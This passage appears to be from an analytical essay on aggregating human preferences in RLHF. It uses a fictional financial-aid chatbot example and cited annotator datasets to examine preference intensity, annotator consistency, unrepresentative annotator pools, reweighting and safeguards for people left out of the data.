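Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should make personalisation the normal approach. For example, if 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a single model serves one group badly, but a personalised model can give everyone the style they want. She reports that personalised models outperformed others by 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models.

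Developers can personalise a chatbot by storing what a user has said and including it with each new prompt, by training a small add-on to the model for each user, or by splitting the reward into a shared part and a user-specific part. If they have separate reward models for a few groups, as in MaxMin-RLHF, they can also train one chatbot per group and match each user to the closest group. This requires far less data about each user, but it will serve people badly if they don't resemble any of the groups.

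The chatbot also has to infer each student's income group. If it gets the group wrong with probability e, welfare is 0.28 × (1 − e), which is better than always showing the aid information only if e is below about 29%. Failing to show the information to a low-income student loses 1, while showing it to a high-income student loses 0.1, so the chatbot should show it whenever the chance that a student has a low income is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it acted on the more likely group instead, it would miss many students who need the information.

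Asking students avoids much of this guesswork. If the time and annoyance of a short question about financial aid lower each student's welfare by less than 0.08, asking everyone gives higher welfare than showing everyone the aid information, provided they answer correctly. Some won't, because students who have never heard of the grant may not realise they need it. It may be better to mention the grant in one line and let students ask for more. When a response can include something for each group with little inconvenience to the others, the conflict comes partly from offering annotators only two choices.

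### Decisions that affect other people

Gârbacea claims that personalisation helps users with minority preferences without making the service worse for anyone else. This is plausible if a response affects only the person who reads it. But suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to screen tenants. One method saves the landlord some work, worth 0.1, but wrongly rejects an applicant, who loses 1. A chatbot personalised to the landlord would use that method, and further fine-tuning to the landlord's preferences would not help the applicant.

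Some decisions have only one outcome for everybody. A hospital can't give the same kidney to two patients, and a self-driving car can't both swerve and stay on course. If every owner could personalise their car's ethics, many might choose to protect passengers, which would put pedestrians at greater risk. In such cases the developer has to weigh people's interests against each other, using a rule like those compared above.

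Many requests fall in between. A user who wants a persuasive political post can choose its tone without affecting anyone else, but false claims in the post affect everyone who reads it. Developers could personalise the tone and apply a common rule to the claims. Gârbacea similarly proposes that models adapt to individuals within safety limits that apply to all users.

Someone still has to set those limits. Users who want looser limits will be in conflict with the people whom looser limits would harm, who may be few but have much more at stake. If developers set the limits by simple majority vote, personalisation will settle disagreements about style, but the grant problem will remain for the decisions that can do the most harm.

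## What do data from real annotators show?

The grant example is fictional, so it can't show how often a minority with a lot at stake faces a majority that barely cares. To find out, we need data that link each annotator's choices, and few public datasets link them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) notes that the major ones either have one annotator per item or give only a combined label.

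The most direct evidence comes from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who estimated individual preferences in four datasets and calculated how each person would fare under different rules.

### Four datasets

| Dataset | What people chose between | Comparisons per person | Features | Correct predictions on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two hypothetical patients | 480 | 5 | 87.8% |
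| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 45 | 7 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a car's path | 69 | 20 | 60.1% |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot responses | 57 | 15 | 74.5% |

The kidney features include years on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. The food data cover 19 people with different roles in a food distribution programme. Community Alignment is a public dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses. They used a language model to turn each chatbot response into a long list of numbers, then condensed the differences between responses into 15 interpretable features.

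For each person, they looked for the feature weights that best predict that person's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Person i's stake in a choice between x and y is then

stakeᵢ(x, y) = |wᵢ · (features of x − features of y)|,

where wᵢ is the person's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. As with any such fit, people who answer more consistently get larger estimated stakes.

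### Who loses under each rule

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared four rules: maximising average utility, ordinary RLHF on anonymous choices, following a random annotator, and maximising average utility subject to a minimum level of welfare for each person. They measured welfare as the gain over a coin toss, so a person with a negative score would be better off if the system chose at random.

On Community Alignment, some annotators had negative scores under each of the first three rules. This can happen even if no minority has intense preferences. If someone's tastes are opposed to the average on most questions, a system that follows the average will usually disappoint them, and so will a randomly chosen annotator.

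Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. If one of them left the dataset, the system could move back towards the overall optimum and everyone else would gain. When choices were precise, following a random annotator spread welfare most evenly in all four datasets, and RLHF was a distant second.

### How popular was the better option?

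Following a random annotator does worst when a minority with intense preferences faces a nearly indifferent majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues generally did not find this pattern, and we can calculate from their figures how far the data were from it.

For a choice between two options, let v be the share of people who prefer the option with higher welfare minus the share who prefer the other. A random annotator picks the better option with probability (1 + v)/2, which on average achieves a fraction v of the greatest possible gain over a coin toss. Over many choices, the fraction achieved is the average of v, weighted by the difference in welfare between the options. In the grant example, v is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the loss compared with always picking the better option is 160% of the possible gain.

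| Dataset | Average lead of the more popular option | Welfare lost by following a random annotator | Average support for the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 92% |
| Community Alignment | 60 points | 26.0% | 87% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 52 points | 31.0% | 85% |
| Moral Machine | 41 points | 41.8% | 79% |
| Grant example | 60 points | 160% | 20% |

The last column follows from the losses and uses the same weights. All four datasets show the opposite of the grant example: a large majority usually preferred the option with higher estimated welfare, and support for it was strongest where the most welfare was at stake.

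The majority may still oppose the better option in some choices. Because v is negative in those cases, they account for at most the share of the total welfare at stake given as the loss in the table, which is 16% in the kidney data and 42% in the Moral Machine data. The true shares may be much smaller. But a rare kind of question on which a minority has a great deal at stake would barely change the average.

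The kind of disagreement also varied between datasets. In the kidney and food data, most participants agreed on the direction in which each feature should count but differed over how much. In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data, many features had large numbers of people on both sides. People who agree on direction can still make different choices. For example, two people may both favour recipients who are poorer and closer, yet disagree when the poorer recipient is farther away. This may be why votes on food distribution were closer than those on chatbot responses.

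### How reliable are the estimated stakes?

These results depend on how well the fitted weights capture what people care about, and the weights for the Moral Machine are poor. The individual Moral Machine models had a log loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. They predicted 60% of new choices correctly but were far too confident, and the analysis treats this confidence as strength of preference. Errors in the weights can also make people seem to disagree more than they do.

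Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested how precisely they could estimate the effect of each person's participation on everyone else's welfare. They split each person's answers into two random halves and made the estimates separately from each half. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.90 for kidney allocation, 0.46 for food, 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for the Moral Machine. We should therefore be cautious about identifying the particular people who make a floor greatly reduce others' welfare, especially in the last two datasets.

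Stakes are also hard to estimate for the most consistent people. If a simple rule explains every answer a person gives, only a penalty on large weights keeps the estimates finite. Answering more questions can reduce the penalty's effect, so the size of the estimated stakes for perfectly consistent people depends partly on how many questions they answered.

The conclusions held when Wojtowicz and colleagues repeated the analysis with squared features, which allow the tenth year on a waiting list to matter more or less than the first. The new model predicted choices better only for kidney allocation. If the new model were correct, using the original would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of welfare, depending on the dataset. This suggests that the shape of the utility function matters little here, but it doesn't test whether consistent people have more at stake.

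A missing feature could hide the pattern. Suppose none of the 15 Community Alignment features captures whether a response mentions financial aid. A low-income student who always picks the response that mentions aid would then seem to choose erratically, and the model would estimate that the student cares very little, even though such students are the group we are looking for.

### Lasting differences or changes of mind?

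When annotators disagree because their needs or tastes differ, any response the system gives will be worse for some of them, but disagreement caused by careless clicking may not involve anyone's interests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

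The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that individual tastes or ambiguous requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Xu and colleagues infer that annotation error alone explains fewer than 25%, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the researchers judged the causes by reading the responses. A person can have a sensible reason to prefer the shorter answer today and still choose the longer one tomorrow. We have to ask the same person again to separate lasting differences from changes of mind.

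Several studies have done so, or have found people who happened to judge nearly the same thing twice:

| Study | What people judged again | How often the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | The same two kidney patients, over up to two weeks | 6 to 20% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same two chatbot responses, three days later | 32% |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | The same or a nearly identical chatbot exchange | 20% moved by at least 15 points out of 100 |
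| Ghafouri and colleagues | The harmfulness of a request in different words | 29% moved by more than 15 points out of 100 |

For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to choose between kidney patients in at least three sessions. People changed their answers more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning and consider fewer features over time, while other people's answers seemed to change at random. The first kind of change may reflect a considered new view, which a developer might want to respect.

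In kidney allocation, disagreement between people seems to be mostly lasting. Some of the data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which questioned participants over ten sessions. When a question was repeated, participants changed their answer 6.9% of the time. The average majority lead was 66 points. If every vote had that lead, two random people would disagree on 28% of choices. If some votes were unanimous and the rest evenly split, they would disagree on 17%, the minimum possible with that average. People therefore disagreed with one another at least twice as often as they changed their own answers. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

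It is less clear whether annotators have lasting differences over chatbot responses. MultiPref's rate of disagreement doesn't establish this on its own, because random errors could produce a rate as high. Suppose four annotators have identical preferences, but each picks the response they like less 20% of the time. Each would then change their answer 32% of the time if asked again, as in the study with the three-day gap, and the four would fail to agree on 59% of pairs. Random errors may not explain MultiPref's rate of 39%, because its tasks and annotators were different from those in that study, and the 39% excludes pairs on which nobody had a strong preference.

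Ratings have the same problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper argues that developers should check whether people have a preference at all before deciding how to combine preferences. In PRISM, one of the two datasets studied, a person's ratings of two nearly identical exchanges differed by 24 points on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the high-income students' stake of 0.1 would be only 10 points. Combining ratings from many people cancels out random errors, even large ones, but not errors that lean in one direction.

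In the other dataset, which covers harmful requests, the errors may be biased in one direction. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Any method that treats consistency as a sign of intensity gives the stricter annotators more weight, whether or not the developer intends it.

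Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the difference in consistency between annotators. This is mildly reassuring about methods that estimate stakes. If the finding held more widely, these methods would be unlikely to underestimate the stakes of a whole social group just because its members choose less reliably. However, the dataset had only 100 annotators, and the researchers could not rule out small effects.

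### When people say how strongly they feel

Some datasets record strength of preference directly. MultiPref annotators marked the better response as either slightly or significantly better, and in HelpSteer2 the gap between two scores gives similar information. Zhang and colleagues found strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs, so the remaining 28% and 9% had strong preferences on one side only.

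The grant example has this form. The figures don't show how often the side with the stronger preference was the minority, though anyone with the individual labels could check. Even with those labels, three to five annotators are too few to distinguish a 20% minority from one unusual person. Most of the disagreements were also about things like length and format, where even a strong preference may have little effect on welfare.

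*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test of whether people who report a strong preference also choose more consistently, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They favoured the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better.

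If errors are independent and we ignore ties, these rates imply that a strong preference corresponds to about twice the utility difference of a slight one. That ratio would be enough to overturn a 60/40 vote but not an 80/20 one. Participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they had a more direct stake in the answers than most annotators do. But with so few judgements, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the test is too small to settle the question.

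### Options that nobody offered

Annotators can only express a preference between the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, gives the example of a chatbot user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the comparisons can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

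The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries to see how common this is. Participants chose among responses expressing different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Their choices varied widely within each country, but 21 language models answering the same questions in English covered only 41% of the preferences the survey found. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one expressing traditional values. When they instead asked the model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

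They used this second method to collect Community Alignment, so it is a better dataset than most for finding neglected minorities. The method still depends on the model to generate the right alternatives. If it never writes a response about financial aid, nobody can choose one. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 sets of responses, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in words. A researcher could search these explanations for people who say they need a response, as well as those who say they like it.

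Even a complete record of what annotators want may leave out the people the decision affects most. In the kidney data, a participant's estimated stake measures how firmly they hold their view about who should get the organ, but not what either patient would gain or lose. The Moral Machine likewise recorded the opinions of people who were in no danger from the car.

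## What happens when those with most at stake are not among the annotators?

The participants in the kidney and Moral Machine studies made choices on behalf of people who had no say. How much this matters for an AI system depends on why the people with most at stake are missing. The annotator pool may include too few of them, or none. They may be people who never use the system but bear the consequences when others do.

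### Too few low-income annotators

Suppose the college chatbot's developer measures every annotator's utilities perfectly, but low-income students make up a share s of the pool instead of their true 20%. Measured welfare then favours the aid information only if s is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. In a pool with 5% low-income students, the aid information scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and other content scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The developer picks other content, although at low-income students' true 20% share, the scores would be 0.20 for the aid information and 0.08 for other content.

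Survey researchers correct for this by reweighting. Suppose the pool has 1,000 annotators, 50 of whom have low incomes.

1. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the pool. This gives a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 for low-income annotators and 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, for the others.
2. Multiply each annotator's utilities by their weight. The 50 low-income annotators now count as 200 people and the other 950 as 800.
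3. Average the results. The aid information scores 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.20, and other content 800 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.08.

Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, called poststratification, for preference datasets.

If the annotators only vote, however, correcting the group sizes isn't enough. These are the totals for every 100 annotators in the same pool:

| How votes count | Aid information | Other content |
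|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 5 | 95 |
| Weighted by population share | 20 | 80 |
| Weighted by stake | 5 | 9.5 |
| Weighted by both | 20 | 8 |

The two corrections give the right answer only when applied together. Stake weights alone fail because they multiply the votes of a group with too few annotators.

Reweighting also makes the estimates less precise, because a few people's answers count for a lot. Leslie Kish's formula, the usual one for the equivalent sample size, divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. This gives 1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.84²), or about 679 with unrounded weights. The 1,000 annotators therefore tell the developer about as much as 679 representative ones would.

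| Low-income annotators out of 1,000 | Weight on each | Equivalent representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 900 |
| 50 | 4 | 679 |
| 10 | 20 | 215 |
| 1 | 200 | 25 |

The formula assumes that utilities vary equally within each group. If they vary ten times as much among low-income students, in line with their stakes, the pool with 50 of them is equivalent to only about 258 representative annotators.

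Reweighting requires the developer to know which group each annotator belongs to and how large each group is in the population. The low-income annotators must also resemble the low-income students outside the pool. Suppose the 50 in the pool have already finished college and would gain only 0.3 from the aid information, giving it a weighted score of 0.06. The developer would again pick other content and could not detect the mistake from the pool's data.

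### Annotators are not voters

Even a pool with the right mix of annotators can leave a group out of the comparisons that matter to it. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that social choice theory usually assumes a fixed set of voters who each rank every candidate. In RLHF, annotators see only a few of the endless possible responses, and nothing guarantees which annotators see which responses.

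Suppose five randomly chosen annotators judge each pair of responses. If 5% of the pool have low incomes, 77% of the pairs will have no low-income annotator. Even at the correct share of 20%, about a third of the pairs will have none. For those pairs, the developer has to infer low-income students' views from their answers about other pairs.

Some annotators also do far more work than others. In Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, the median annotator of 3,603 completed 26 conversations, and the most active completed 249. Standard training weights every comparison equally, so a person who submits ten times as many has ten times the influence. If low-income students made up 20% of annotators but each submitted a quarter as many ratings as the others, they would supply less than 6% of the ratings. This is below the threshold of 1/11, even though the pool matches the population.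 The developer can fix this by giving each person the same total weight, but only if the records show which answers came from the same person.

### When nobody from the group takes part

Reweighting fails at s = 0 because there are no answers to multiply. Suppose every annotator is a high-income student. The low-income students might gain 1 from the aid information, or they might gain nothing from either response. The annotators' answers are the same in both cases, so every rule for combining them must pick the same response in both. Asking the annotators again, timing their answers or having them rate responses instead of voting makes no difference.

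Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from the responses, prompts and annotators in the data to new ones. More data from the same pool of annotators can help with new responses and prompts, but it can't show what people outside that pool have at stake.

We can still work out when the missing answers could change the result, provided we know the size of the missing group. Suppose a share a of the affected people is missing, the others gain d on average from one of two responses, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. The missing people can lose at most 1 each from that response, so it is certain to have the higher welfare only if

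(1 − a) × d > a, or d > a / (1 − a).

With a fifth of the people missing, d must be above 0.25. The high-income students gain only 0.1 from other content, so that content's welfare advantage could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.28. An incomplete pool of annotators can therefore settle only questions on which its members have a lot at stake. On other questions, they lose little by giving way to the missing people.

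### People affected by someone else's chatbot

Recruiting more users as annotators doesn't help people who are affected by the system but never use it. Suppose a landlord's chatbot screens tenants by a method that raises the landlord's welfare by 0.1 per use but lowers each wrongly rejected applicant's by 1. A perfectly representative sample of landlords would unanimously choose this method, but it lowers total welfare if it wrongly rejects more than one applicant per ten uses.

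Before weighting anyone's answers, the developer has to decide whose interests count. The risk researcher Seth Baum calls this the question of standing. He separates it from the questions of how to measure people's views and how to combine them, and argues that designers must settle it in advance. Rejected applicants clearly have an interest in how the chatbot screens tenants. It is less clear whether to count neighbours, or future tenants who might pay higher rents if landlords accept riskier applicants. The developer can't decide this from the annotation data, because the data come from people it has already chosen to include.

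A representative sample of the public, which Coyne's authority model calls for, would include some tenants, but the people harmed by a particular system may be a tiny part of the population. If 1% of people apply to landlords who use the chatbot, a representative pool of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. Such a pool may have a good claim to speak for the public, but the developer may still learn little from it about what the applicants have at stake.

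Whose interests the annotations reflect also depends on the instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to choose according to their own opinion. That is a sensible way to learn what users want, but it gives a landlord no reason to consider the applicant. If the developer instead asks which response would be best for everyone affected, annotators have to judge other people's interests, which they may do badly.

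### Does the choice of annotators change the result?

The best evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate their responses from 1 to 100. The researchers matched their American and British samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender.

The researchers then used these two samples to simulate different annotator pools. They drew a small group at random, found the model the group rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would serve everyone. They did this for pools of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole sample, and for pools of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. They measured welfare by people's average rating of the chosen model and by how often people rated it best among the models they saw.

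Small pools were more likely to choose a model with lower welfare. In the American sample, pools of men also chose worse models for the population than representative pools of the same size did. But pools of white people appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative pools did, while leaving non-white people worse off. A likely reason is that white people make up most of the sample, so 100 of them give a more precise estimate of what most people like. A developer who looked only at average welfare could conclude that excluding non-white people had improved the choice.

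No pool of annotators could have chosen a model that suited everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it best no more than 45% of the time.

These results show that the choice of annotators can affect groups differently, but they don't measure how much people had at stake. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's ratings may not be comparable with another's. The census matching also left out income, so a sample could count as representative while containing too few low-income people. All participants spoke English, and the full dataset still overrepresents white, Western and educated people.

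People missing from the pool might also have asked different questions. In PRISM, participants chose their own topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more often than younger people did. Most of the differences the researchers tested were not statistically significant, and people from different backgrounds often asked about the same things. Still, a pool without low-income students might ask few questions about paying for college, so the grant would rarely come up in training.

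Recent papers differ on how much annotators' backgrounds matter. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, an evaluation framework with representative sampling, and argues that a single overall score can hide disagreements between populations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), however, reports little difference between groups. For each scenario, ten people chose between two actions, one of which showed a particular trait. Across 23,000 judgements, people in every recorded demographic group chose the action showing the trait at similar rates.

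This suggests that the mix of annotators may not matter much for some questions. But groups with the same average rate can disagree about individual scenarios. If one group favours the trait in half the scenarios and another favours it in the other half, both have a rate of 50%.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually can't check whether an annotator pool has gaps. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six language model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The detailed figures it gives on annotators' backgrounds come from two projects published in 2022.

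| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic (early assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under |
| Education | 90% with a university degree | More than 70% with a university degree |

None of these figures measures income. But OpenAI's pool must have included few people who never went to college, perhaps because they couldn't afford it. Anthropic also selected the most prolific workers on a crowdsourcing platform, which may have excluded people with less time to spare.

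Chalkidis found no comparable information for later models. OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 onwards give no details of the annotators. Meta described how it tested candidate annotators for Llama 2, but not how many it hired or who they were. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen do not describe how the companies selected annotators. These companies may have recruited diverse pools, but users have no way to tell.

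Academic researchers often leave out the same details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90% of tasks, but gave annotators' language proficiency for only 24%. They often omitted age, gender and other background information. Reporting improved until about 2022 and then levelled off. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models gave fewer details than papers that used them to build datasets.

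Datasets may be least likely to record the annotator details most closely related to stakes. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported no annotator demographics. Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets, but only ten had indicators of economic status, such as income or profession, and only seven recorded whether annotators had relevant experience, for example of online abuse. Without such information, a developer couldn't identify the people most affected in order to give them more weight.

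### Predicting the ratings of the people a text targets

When people label hate speech, a majority vote can hide the targeted group's view if its members make up only a small part of the annotators. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a text is harmful, because it affects them most and they have relevant experience.

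The researchers tried to predict those members' ratings. They used a dataset in which five annotators rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive) and answered questions about their background and experiences online. One model predicted which group a comment targeted. Another predicted an annotator's rating from the comment and details about the annotator, such as age, race and education. Together, the two models estimated how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

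| What the model predicted | Average error from the text alone | Average error with annotator details |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| A targeted group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The average rating of targeted group members | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Targeted group members' ratings of comments they found offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The details reduced the error in every row, but the remaining errors are large. An error of 0.80 is a fifth of the scale, and it occurs on the comments that matter most to the targeted group. The first model also had trouble identifying the target. In a check of 100 comments, it found exactly the right groups in 58% and at least part of the answer in 81%.

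Accuracy varied between small groups too. The average error was below 0.66 for non-binary annotators but above 1.24 for transgender annotators. A developer therefore can't assume a method accurate for one minority will be accurate for another.

If a group had no annotators, the model would have to rely on what it has learned from other people and on associations with the words in the description. Its predictions might be right, but no one could check them against the dataset. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such predictions are no substitute for recruiting minority annotators, and suggest using them to find texts on which a particular community should be consulted.

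### Recruiting the missing people

Targeted recruitment is the most direct remedy because it provides new information. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers define the target population, set quotas for different groups and recruit through several channels. Developers choose which groups get quotas, so they can still miss groups they didn't think to list.

The pool doesn't have to match the population's makeup. If utilities vary ten times as much among low-income students as among the others, a developer with 1,000 places gets the most precise estimate of welfare by recruiting about 714 low-income students. After reweighting, this pool is as informative as about 2,650 representative annotators. Without reweighting, the low-income students would have far too much influence.

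Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted group may put themselves at risk by identifying themselves to a company recruiting annotators. Less intrusive questions may help. In their study, annotators' race, which social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem together predicted their ratings about as well as the full set of demographic details.

Once the annotator pool includes some members of a group, the developer can also weight their answers by how much they have at stake. But if the developer underestimates what low-income students stand to gain, the weighted vote will reflect that error, no matter how many of those students the developer recruits.

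### Speaking for people who cannot take part

Patients may be too ill to compare responses, and people who will apply for a flat next year don't know it yet. A developer could ask someone to speak for them, such as a patients' group or a tenants' association. A school counsellor who helps families apply for aid could speak for the low-income students.

The counsellor wouldn't need to measure the students' stakes exactly. Other content has a welfare of 0.08 from the high-income students, so if the 20% who are missing gain G each, the aid information is better when

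0.2 × G > 0.08, or G > 0.4.

If the true gain is 1, the counsellor can underestimate it by more than half and still give the right answer.

But advocates may exaggerate, since they gain influence and lose nothing if the harm falls on others. An organisation may also speak mainly for its most active members. The developer usually chooses the advocates, so it can choose ones likely to agree with it. It is safer to ask advocates for evidence that others can check, such as how many students miss out on the grant and how much money they lose, than to give them a fixed number of votes.

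Simulated raters are cheaper than human ones. A developer could describe a low-income student to a language model and ask which response that student would prefer. But whoever writes the description decides what the student is like, and the model may answer with a stereotype. Running the simulation a thousand times doesn't provide a thousand independent opinions, because every answer comes from the same model.

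Newer prediction methods still depend on real annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group's judgements. This approach predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling each annotator separately. But the groups come from annotators' answers, so the method can't form one for people who didn't annotate.

### Protections set in advance

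A developer can also protect people without knowing their preferences, by limiting what the system may do. The welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues computed, by contrast, protect only people whose preferences are in the data. For example, the college chatbot might have to mention financial aid in one line whenever a student asks about costs. If reading that line lowers each high-income student's welfare by 0.01, the rule raises total welfare whenever each low-income student gains more than 0.04. Weak evidence is enough to justify a protection that burdens the majority so little.

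Anthropic uses written principles of this kind in what it calls Claude's constitution. Chalkidis reports that the principles draw partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that for Claude 3 the company added one encouraging respect for disability rights. He thinks this addition probably came from a study in which members of the public said AI systems should be adaptable for people with disabilities. A principle like this can protect disabled people even if few of them are annotators, though annotators or AI models still have to judge whether a response follows it.

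Someone has to choose the protections, and Chalkidis concludes that in all six model families the development team most likely set the objectives on the company's behalf. Governments can instead set some protections by law, which gives people whom no company recruits a say if they can influence the government. Both approaches cover only harms that somebody foresaw.

Protections that burden users more need stronger evidence. Banning the landlord's screening method would leave every landlord who uses it 0.1 worse off, so whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how often the method wrongly rejects applicants. The developer can find out by auditing a sample of the method's decisions, without asking landlords or applicants which response they prefer.
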